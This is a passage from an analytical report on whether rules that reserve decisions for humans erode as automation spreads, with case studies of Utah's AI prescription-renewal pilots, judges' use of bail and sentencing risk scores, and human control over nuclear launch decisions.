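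The board could therefore object to the exception but not block it. In Tsebelis's terms it was not a veto holder, even though it represents the profession that the carve-out protects. Its protest still had some effect. The office later set up a joint working group with the board, invited it to examine the data, and asked it to help judge about 40 proposals for new pilots.

The two sides also disagree about what to compare the software with. The board compares it with what a careful doctor does at each renewal. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compares it with ordinary practice, where a doctor covering for a colleague may approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. The office concluded that requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record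 would hold it to a higher standard than several existing services meet.

The office's argument has weaknesses, as it partly admits in its memo. There is little good data on how carefully doctors review refills, and a pharmacist giving an emergency refill at least talks to the patient. Missing records also matter most for patients with long-term illnesses, like Doctronic's. But if the office describes ordinary practice correctly, human drift helped make the exception possible, because doctors had kept the sole right to renew prescriptions while giving many renewals little attention, which became an argument for letting software do it.

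Federal law is a further obstacle, and Utah cannot waive it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The state has made a written exception, while the federal rule is unchanged but loses its effect because nobody enforces it. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would create a written federal exception too, letting AI prescribe approved drugs where state law authorises this, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

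### Wider in some ways, narrower in others

Mello warned early of "scope creep" in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). She describes how people agree to one use of AI in healthcare and soon find they have let in much more than they intended.

The number of exceptions has grown, as she feared. Legion joined Doctronic within months, and by October Utah had pilots with four companies (Bruce 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Doctronic has held talks with officials in Arizona and hopes to add drugs to its list once the system proves safe. Its founders left out all injectable drugs at first, but mention some diabetes and weight-loss injections as possible additions.

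Within the original pilot, however, the state has tightened the limits. In a May memo, it proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and adding checks for blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. Patients taking any of three blood thinners would have to see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice. Later slides for the board show that one drug had been removed from the list and that the terms now clarified liability.

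The board's members had publicly raised the concerns about particular drugs, so people without a veto helped narrow the exception. They seem to have had more influence over its details than over whether it should exist. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The pace has also been slow. After seven months Doctronic was still in phase one, with a physician approving every renewal. Either few patients had used the service or the state was in no hurry. The office welcomed the software's caution when it commented on the five-month figures, and said it was not rushing to reduce that caution.

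### What would show growth or a stable limit

Counting permissions can exaggerate how far a carve-out has eroded. The share of cases decided with no human, the simplest measure, had not visibly changed under either new exception. Physicians still approved all of Doctronic's renewals at the last report, and no screening programme is known to let Vara's software clear scans on its own. Both could change quickly because the legal work is partly done.

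The share of mammograms that the software clears at each site would show whether the exception is growing. If a programme raised the operating point over a few years so that the software cleared 70 per cent of scans instead of 40 per cent, the exception would have grown even though the certificate still covered only "clearly normal" scans. The programme could justify this if radiologists kept reading a sample of the cleared scans and found no more missed cancers than before. Without those samples, it would have no good way to tell whether the software was missing more cancers.

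The exception for prescriptions could grow through longer drug lists, smaller review samples, or permission to change doses and start new treatments. Permission to change doses and start treatments would be the clearest break, because the present exception depends on a doctor having made the original decision. The agreement with Doctronic ends by October 2027, even with its one extension, and the state must then let the exception lapse or find another legal basis for it. If the legislature made the temporary waiver permanent without independent results, that would suggest the pilot had become too established to end.

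If regulators widened an exception only after the software had met a standard they set in advance, better software would be enough to explain the growth. Commercial or political pressure would be a more likely explanation if a company missed its standard and moved to the next phase anyway. Legion's pass marks make it possible to check this in Utah, provided the state publishes the results and the number of cases behind them.

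An early comparison of Europe and Utah fits the view that boundaries hold when an institution can veto changes to them. In Europe, Vara's system has a certificate, but whether programmes may use it still depends on national guidelines, and programmes have not adopted it. In Utah, the medical board could not block the waiver, and the number of pilots rose from one to four in ten months. The difference could also have other causes, since Vara's certificate is only a few months old and a missed cancer is more dangerous than most mistaken refills.

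The best evidence that the boundary is stable would be a programme scaling back automation even though doing so cost it money. For instance, ATMON might return a busy site to full reading, and the programme might pay for the extra radiologists until it found the fault. If the programme raised the alarm limits instead, the monitoring would no longer protect the boundary.

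## Does the person who signs still decide? Judges and risk scores

Utah and the makers of mammography software changed who decides by obtaining written exceptions. In sentencing and most bail decisions, the rule still requires a judge to decide, but the judge often first sees a computed estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. If the judge merely confirms that estimate, the carve-out has eroded without a written exception. Courts are a good place to look for this kind of erosion because researchers have compared judges' decisions with and without such estimates.

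### What the law reserves for the judge

The leading American case is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with his scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The scores rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned that rating when refusing probation. Loomis appealed, partly because COMPAS's maker treats its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how the tool had weighed the facts about him.

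The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also may not be the determining factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and the report must include a warning about the tool's limits, such as the fact that it bases its predictions on data about groups.

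These limits are hard to enforce because they concern how a judge reasons. The judge who sentenced Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. But someone who has already seen a score cannot easily know what they would have done without it. An appeal court has no way to find out either, because a judge who relied heavily on the score could list the same independent reasons as one who did not.

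In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts. The word "solely" leaves a gap for decisions in which a human takes only a nominal part. Green found the same gap in many oversight policies.

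The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, the agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could have had no protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency could deny making any decision.

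Under the SCHUFA ruling, the lender's reliance on the score matters more than who signs the refusal, but the court did not say how much reliance counts as strong. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. This high rate of agreement could arise because banks follow the score, or because people with poor scores usually have other problems that a bank would notice anyway. It is also unsettled how far the ruling's reasoning applies to a judge who reads a risk score.

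The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Makers must design such systems so that people can oversee them. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the postponement that gave medical devices until August 2028 moved the date for courts to December 2027. The Act's preamble states that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", but a preamble only guides interpretation. Since February 2025, the Act has banned predictions, based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The Act less clearly covers points checklists that a clerk can add up by hand, and most of the tools researchers have studied are of that kind.

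### How the Public Safety Assessment is built

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is such a checklist. Its designers, funded by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, searched a dataset of 750,000 observations for facts associated with missing court or being arrested again. They estimated how much each fact raised the odds of misconduct and, according to *Man and machine*, rounded the results to whole numbers so that staff could add them up easily. The PSA's formula is public, unlike that of COMPAS.

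The PSA uses nine factors. All but age concern the current charge or the person's record, and the tool does not use race or sex. It combines the factors in different ways to produce separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for new crime, plus a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime.

| Factor | Points for missing court | Points for new crime | Points for violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
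| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge was pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
| Earlier felony conviction | (see row above) | 1 | (see row above) |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two; 2 for more | 1 for one or two; 2 for more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one; 4 for more | 1 for one; 2 for more | – |
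| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 22 and accused of shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier conviction, for a misdemeanour. He missed a hearing eight months ago and has never been sentenced to jail.

For the risk of missing court, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. The total is 4 out of 7, which the tool converts to level 4 on the six-point scale. For the risk of a new crime, he gets 2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. The total is 7 out of 13, or level 5. For the risk of violence, he gets 2 points, fewer than the 4 required for the flag.

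If the police had arrested Daniel after his 23rd birthday, with the same record, he would have lost the 2 points for age and dropped to level 4 for new crime. Any system with cut-offs has such jumps. Researchers can use them to measure how much risk scores influence judges, because people just above and just below a cut-off are otherwise much alike.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a second formula combines the three scores with other information, including how much risk the county will tolerate. It then recommends that the judge set either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without depositing money. Because risk tolerance is a policy choice, two counties could give Daniel the same scores and opposite recommendations.

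### What the accuracy figures mean

Researchers usually measure such tools by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who later missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. *Man and machine* cites a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the tools rank roughly two out of three pairs of defendants correctly, or slightly more.

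A risk tool with an AUC near 0.7 can mislabel many defendants. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released. Such a tool might label 120 of them high-risk, along with 240 of the 800 who would appear. Two-thirds of the people it labels high-risk would then have appeared. A stricter cut-off would reduce these false alarms but flag fewer of the 200 who would miss court.

The AUC also measures only how well a tool ranks people. A judge may want to know whether "high risk" means a 15 or a 50 per cent chance of trouble, which depends on calibration, or how closely predicted risks match what happens. Few studies report calibration. A missed hearing is also a more reliable outcome to predict than a new arrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol.

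At this level of accuracy, how often a judge follows the recommendations is not a clear measure of how well the judge is doing the job. A judge who departs from a recommendation may know something relevant that isn't among the nine factors, such as a threat the defendant made in court.

### Kentucky judges returned to their habits

In 2011, Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied its effects using data on more than a million criminal cases. Immediately after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to an Intercept article (2020) that draws on her 2018 study. The rise was larger for defendants whom the tool rated low or moderate risk.

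By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial rise had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". According to her abstract in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), the number of people released before trial had increased only slightly, presumably because many of those who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Missed hearings and crime before trial also increased.

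The 2011 law stayed in force, but judges drifted away from it and relied more on their own judgement. The drift view implies the opposite, that judges would defer more to the score as it became part of their routine.

The study compares Kentucky before and after the law, so something else, such as a public reaction to a particular crime, could have contributed to the later decline. But Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a research group, also noticed judges overriding the tool.

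### A recommendation without new information

Some of the initial jump had little to do with the prediction. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could already see whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. The law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used this difference as a natural experiment. It analyzed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring method did not change.

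With the recommendation, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to the trend for high-risk ones. The recommendation added no information about the defendant, so it should have had no effect if judges used the tool only for its predictions.

Albright also compared cases near the cut-off. Kentucky's tool at the time gave up to 24 points, and 14 or more meant high risk. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off got lenient bail 13.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. The gap was already 6.1 points before the law, because defendants just below the cut-off had a milder label and were less likely to have a felony conviction. The recommendation therefore accounts for the remaining 7.6 points. That is a large effect, given that only 16 per cent of defendants with exactly 14 points got lenient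 bail.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the law also obliged judges to consider the score, so some who had ignored it before may have learned something from it afterwards. Albright estimates that judges had already consulted the risk level in about 81 per cent of cases, and correcting for the rest lowers the effect at the cut-off from 7.6 to 6.2 points.

Albright argues that the recommendation changed who gets the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a human takes the blame for a machine. Convenience may also have mattered, because a judge who wanted to override the recommendation had to give the pretrial officer a reason over the phone, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Under either explanation, judges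 followed the recommendation for reasons other than trust in its accuracy.

Some of this influence came from the legislature's choice of cut-off rather than from the scores themselves. About 90 per cent of defendants scored below the cut-off of 14, but only 32 per cent got lenient bail before the law. With the same scores, the legislature could have kept bail as it was by setting the cut-off at 4, or told judges to be harsher by setting it at 2.

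Judges in areas with more Black defendants followed the lenient recommendation less often than other judges, so the recommendation widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

### What changed in Dane County

In the Dane County trial, seeing the PSA's recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often. The counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues also show which kinds of decisions changed.

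| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge agreed when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge agreed when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |

The judge was almost exactly as strict overall with the recommendation as without it. The recommendation seems to have led the judge to set cash bail more often for people the tool rated as risky and less often for the others, and the two changes cancelled out. The overall rate of cash bail alone would not have shown this influence.

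The judge saw the recommendations and still rejected nearly half of those for cash bail. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If a court had to decide whether judges in Dane County "draw strongly" on the score, the judge's rejection rate would be good evidence that they do not.

The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that simply following the PSA would have led to more mistakes than the judge made about who would miss court or commit a violent crime. In particular, the county would have demanded cash from more people who would have caused no trouble. By contrast, in the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, a machine-learning model outperformed judges. The tools are very different, so both results may be right. A court's good reasons for overruling a nine-factor checklist might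 not apply to a better model.

The trial may understate the tool's influence. A judge who sees the tool's recommendations in half of all cases learns how it sorts people and may begin to sort them the same way in the other half. That would shrink the measured difference between the two halves even as the tool's influence grew.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to jail or prison. Those who qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

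The score therefore clearly influenced judges, but they still gave alternative sentences to fewer than half of the people recommended for them. The overall rate of imprisonment for nonviolent offenders did not change. As in Dane County, some people got harsher treatment and others milder. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

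Part of the explanation is that judges did not share the tool's aim. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges traditionally consider them less to blame and sentence them more leniently. Introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the rise would have been about 15 points.

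This is good evidence that judges were still deciding. When they departed from the scores, they were applying a principle about punishment that the tool left out, not acting at random or out of a general dislike of algorithms. Huq would keep this kind of moral judgement away from machines. But the same discretion also helped widen racial gaps in the courts that responded most to the scores, because judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

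*Judging Risk* also found that Virginia judges' use of risk assessment was "highly variable" and, in a survey, that their attitudes towards it were quite divided. A modest average may therefore combine judges who follow the score closely with others who ignore it.

### Modest effects, at most

*Man and machine*, a March 2026 review, concludes that risk-scoring tools have had "at most modest effects" on decisions about bail and sentencing. It finds no sign that judges rely on them too much.

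The review's meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found an apparently larger effect, in which risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). If 40 per cent of defendants would be locked up without the tool, that ratio would mean about 30 per cent with it. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Places that adopt a tool have often already decided to lock up fewer people, so that policy, rather than the tool, may explain the lower odds. The American Constitution Society (2018) notes that reducing jail and prison populations is often the stated goal of adopting a tool.

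The evidence is also limited because nearly all of it comes from a few American tools, most of them simple checklists. The review identified only one court or parole system that used advanced machine learning, Pennsylvania's parole board. Studies of checklists can't rule out that a language model that reads the whole file and drafts the judge's reasons would have much more influence than a number from 1 to 6, because the judge would have to do more work to disagree.

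For the tools they cover, though, the studies count against the drift view. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia moved away from following the recommendations, even though large caseloads and little time for each bail decision would be expected to make them more deferential. Judges may differ from radiologists in having a professional tradition of independence. They also have reason to distrust the scores, because their accuracy is so limited.

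### Released without a judge

Kentucky has taken judges out of some release decisions. Under its Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol, court staff release certain defendants based on their risk score and the charge. The state's Supreme Court authorized this, and the protocol became mandatory on 1 January 2017. *Pretrial Services Overview*, by Darcy, Dufeck and colleagues, describes how it works.

After an arrest, a staff member enters the details of the charge and interviews the defendant. A specialist calculates the PSA. If the defendant's risk is low or moderate and the charge is a non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanour, the staff release the defendant. Otherwise they must call a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The judge receives the scores, a recommendation, the police account and the criminal record, and makes the decision.

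The exception has grown. A version of the programme began in 2015, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, and by 2017 staff had to use it for most misdemeanours and could use it for many low-level felonies. The Supreme Court widened it in April 2020, during the pandemic. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page now lists misdemeanours and certain felonies from Class D, the least serious class, and states that eligible people are released "without being presented to a judge".

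A staff member still handles each case, but only checks whether it meets the criteria, without weighing whether this particular person should go home. The judge is not involved. A rule that combines a score with a list of charges determines the outcome for a whole class of cases, and software could apply most of that rule.

The protocol can only release people. A defendant who doesn't qualify goes to a judge, so nobody stays in jail because of a score alone. ChestLink and Vara's mammography software are limited in a similar way, but mistakes are easier to see in Kentucky. When staff release someone who then misses court, the court knows within weeks. The hidden mistakes in bail happen when a judge keeps someone in jail who would have come back.

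Kentucky's courts adopted the protocol without pressure from competitors. Its stated purpose is to release people sooner and save resources for riskier defendants. Most of the decisions it took over were probably tedious. Judges used to make them by phone in a few minutes, at any hour, without seeing the defendant. Abbott's theory suggests that a profession gives up such work first. The Kentucky Supreme Court could have vetoed the protocol but authorized it instead, so there was no obstacle like the one that stopped the move to smaller airline crews in Europe.

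The principled objection to machine judges may also be weaker for release before trial, because someone who wants a human to decide on punishment may not mind a checklist that releases people. In Bansak and Paulson's experiment, people had only a modest preference for a human to make the release decision.

### How judges can ignore the score and still lose cases to it

Kentucky's courts gave the tool more power even though the state's judges overrode it. Both findings can be true because they describe different cases. Studies of judges cover only the decisions that reach a judge, and the protocol determines which ones do.

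Suppose 900 defendants have low or moderate risk scores, so the recommendation for all of them is release without money bail. Of these, 400 face minor charges and 500 face more serious ones. Judges would release 280 of those facing minor charges and 200 of the others. Then a protocol lets staff release everyone facing minor charges.

| | Judges decide every case | Staff release the 400 minor cases |
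|---|---|---|
| Released without money, minor charges | 280 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Released without money, other charges | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Judges' agreement with the recommendation | 480 of 900 (53%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Outcomes that match the recommendation | 480 of 900 (53%) | 600 of 900 (67%) |

The judges' rate of agreement with the tool has fallen from 53 to 40 per cent, although no judge has changed their mind. The rate fell because the easy cases, in which judges agreed with the tool most often, no longer appear in their figures. A researcher who examined only the judges' decisions might conclude that the tool was losing influence. Across the whole system, however, the share of outcomes that match the tool's recommendation has risen from 53 to 67 per cent.

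We can only guess that the courts adopted the protocol because judges were overriding the tool. The timing fits, since the effect of the 2011 law had largely faded a year before the protocol became mandatory, but the programme began in 2015 and its stated aims are speed and efficiency.

Kentucky's carve-out has therefore eroded through exceptions that allow some defendants to be released without a judge. There is little sign that judges have come to defer more to the score in the cases they still decide. Tracking this erosion requires recording the share of arrests that end in release without a judge and the charges eligible for it, as well as how often judges agree with the score.

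### Evidence that would separate influence from agreement

The most useful next step would be to repeat the Dane County trial in the same court after several years, because a rising agreement rate alone would reveal little about why judges and the tool agreed more often. If the effect of showing judges the recommendation had grown from 5.6 to, say, 15 percentage points, judges would be relying on the tool more. If agreement had risen as much in cases where the recommendation was hidden as in cases where it was shown, either the judges would have adopted the tool's way of sorting people or the tool would have moved closer to theirs.

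Researchers could tell these apart by assigning whole courts at random, so that some judges never see the scores and can't learn the tool's patterns from their own cases. Researchers could also ask judges to record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. But a judge who has just committed to an answer may be less willing to change it, so this method could understate the influence of a score that judges normally see before deciding.

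The best test of whether judges still use their own judgment would be how they respond to wrong recommendations. Researchers should not plant false scores in real bail hearings, but they can study the arithmetic mistakes that staff already make. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of errors in calculating sentencing guidelines, which found that mistakenly high or low recommendations did affect sentences. The same method would work for a points checklist like the PSA. If judges followed mistaken scores as readily as correct ones, they would be deferring to the number, even if they overrode many recommendations for other reasons.

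These studies need many cases. The Dane County estimate had a standard error of 2 points with 1,891 cases, so two trials of that size could reliably detect a change in influence only if the influence roughly doubled. Two trials of about 7,500 cases each could detect a change of 3 points. Kentucky's judges made nearly 5,000 initial bail decisions a month in the period Albright studied, so a state of that size could run such a trial every few years.

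## Does rivalry break a boundary nobody can inspect? Nuclear launch authority

Courts make enough decisions for researchers to measure the influence of a risk score. There are no launch decisions to count, and nuclear-armed states keep most of their launch procedures secret, so outsiders have to rely on a rough picture of those procedures, some Cold War history and government promises. Competitive pressure should be strongest here, because a state that reacts too slowly could lose its weapons and its government within half an hour.

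### From the sensor to the launch

Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who used to run the Pentagon's AI centre, lists five functions of American nuclear command in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025): managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. If an attack seemed to be under way, each of the last four functions would lead to the next.

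| Step | What happens in the United States | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, and radars track the missile | Interpret the signals |
| Assessment | Officers compare sources and judge whether the attack is real | Report how confident they are |
| Options | Advisers present strike plans, most of them prepared in peacetime | Select and explain the plans |
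| Order | The President picks a plan and confirms their identity with a code | Give the order |
| Execution | A command centre sends a coded message to missile, submarine and bomber crews | Check the message and act on it, with at least two people acting together |

The President can order a nuclear launch without anyone's consent, but nothing launches unless the crews also act. Both of these final steps require a person. Earlier in the chain, people interpret what machines report, and the sensors keep reporting whether or not anyone agrees. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

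ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, describes two aims of nuclear launch systems. A weapon must never go off without authorisation, and it must always work when a leader authorises it. Adding people to the launch chain helps with the first aim but can hinder the second, because people may die, hesitate or refuse.

In some crises, leaders might have days or weeks to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but they have only minutes if they want to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Suppose an enemy missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, warning and assessment take 8, and sending and executing the order takes 10. The President then has 12 minutes to decide. If a submarine close to the coast fires a missile that arrives in 15 minutes, the President has no time to decide.

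### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

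Petrov worked at the assessment step and could not have launched anything. His superiors might have rejected the alarm even if he had passed it on as real. The episode still shows what a person can add to assessment, because he used a fact about strategy that the satellites could not detect.

His reasoning can be put in numbers. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack in an ordinary month, the satellites detect 99 per cent of attacks, and they raise a false alarm in one month out of 1,000. The chance that an alarm is real is then

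(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1 per cent.

In a crisis, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000. The same alarm from the same satellites would then have about a 50 per cent chance of being real. An officer who ignored politics would misjudge at least one of these alarms.

Better software would produce fewer false alarms, but officers would have more reason to believe each one. If it cut false alarms by 90 per cent, an alarm in an ordinary month would still have only a 9 per cent chance of being real.

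### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union was then developing Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter as only partly automatic.

Soviet leaders first had to activate Perimeter in a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and its links to the military command were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

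Perimeter therefore automated the assessment, the transfer of authority and the delivery of the order. People still decided whether to activate it and whether to fire. The Soviet leadership had considered a version without the duty officers and rejected it.

Such a system could make a hasty launch less likely. A leader who doubted an alarm could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the alarm proved real. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, defended it on these grounds. McGuire says in ChinaTalk that Russian leaders wanted the system because they did not trust their own people to use the weapons. He also says Russia is the only country with an automated decision system, which is hard to reconcile with Hoffman's account of the officers in the bunker.

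The public cannot tell which description fits the system today. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but he did not explain how it worked. It had entered service in 1985, and the American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993. A state can therefore automate much of the chain years before the public in other countries learns of it.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

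In August 2019 the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own system. Their War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a President too little time to respond. After considering other remedies, they suggested an AI system with predetermined responses that could detect an attack, decide and direct American forces. Their outline went further than Perimeter as Hoffman describes it, because it did not include officers who had to agree before a launch.

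The proposal drew quick opposition. Luke O'Brien replied on the same website that an American dead hand should remain a "dead issue". Shanahan, then at the Pentagon, rejected the idea in public that September, although he strongly supported military AI in general. Critics also pointed out that there are no data from real nuclear attacks to train such a system on.

McGuire later argued in ChinaTalk that removing the President from the launch decision would add a large risk for a small gain, because the United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders and expects its crews to obey a valid order. That is a good answer to Lowther and McGiffin as long as enough American weapons would survive a first strike. If too few would survive, the time pressure that worried them would be real.

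### What each government has promised

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI recommended that only humans should be able to authorise using nuclear weapons. McGuire, who was then at the White House, suggested that the government adopt the idea and recalls that Pentagon staff found it weird. In his account, the promise got into the 2022 posture review partly because the staff "had bigger fish to fry". Nobody was asking to give the decision to a machine, so the promise barely constrained them.

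Governments have since made similar statements, which the Arms Control Association has collected. Their wording determines which steps of the chain they protect.

| Statement | Key words | Warning, assessment, options | Order | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, joint paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Critical actions | Yes | Critical actions |
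| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | No |
| US Congress, section 1638 of the 2025 defence act | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Not directly | Assumed | Yes |
| China, white paper, November 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility"; weapons stay "under human control" | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
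| Pakistan, comment to the UN | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No | Supports the principle | No |
| US, national report, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | A human in the loop | Assumed | A human in the loop |
| Russia, national report, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |

The 2022 joint paper is among the broadest, but it doesn't define "critical". Software that discards faint satellite signals before an officer sees them could be critical to informing a decision, or a government could call it routine filtering. Shanahan points out that the paper never mentions AI. The paper's sentence containing "critical" also appeared in a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

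The 2026 American report repeats the 2022 posture review's promise to keep a human in the loop but drops the words "all actions critical to". A single officer reading a software-generated summary might satisfy the new wording. The change may just be loose drafting, but a later government could use it to justify more automation.

Section 1638 protects the other end of the chain. Vaddi reads its phrase "positive human actions" as requiring more than the President's order, so a commander to whom the President had delegated a decision would also have to act. But the section is a statement of policy about what AI "should not compromise", and the quoted words set no penalty.

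India's phrase could cover decisions to move weapons or raise their alert level, as well as decisions to use them. Pakistan supports human control over use and urges nuclear-armed states to endorse it. The outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea repeats the broad wording of 2022, and Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France have endorsed it. France's 2026 report refers to the 2022 promise. Israel and North Korea have made no comparable statement.

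The wording matters for a system like Perimeter, whose sensors establish that an attack has happened before officers decide whether to fire. Such a system seems compatible with the Biden–Xi statement, because humans still make the decision, but it would probably breach the joint paper unless a person also checked the sensors' findings.

Lowther and McGiffin's system is harder to classify. A President who approved its responses in advance could claim to have made the decision, much as a clinician sets a treatment plan that software then applies. Section 1638 covers this case best because it requires a human to act when forces carry out the decision.

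### Promises that nobody can check

The Arms Control Association finds no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle. Russia has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit, but Russia's own term, "decisive role", is no clearer.

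The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a chance to discuss definitions at their 2026 review conference. The conference failed to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

States without nuclear weapons have since tried to apply pressure. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, warning that AI in command and early-warning systems "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons". *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, says that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Another 26 countries that have signed the treaty and 46 observers attended.

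The declaration also attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. Nuclear-armed states were never likely to accept that, and its inclusion may have made it easier for them to ignore the narrower demand about AI. In any case, the 75 parties cannot veto how another state commands its weapons.

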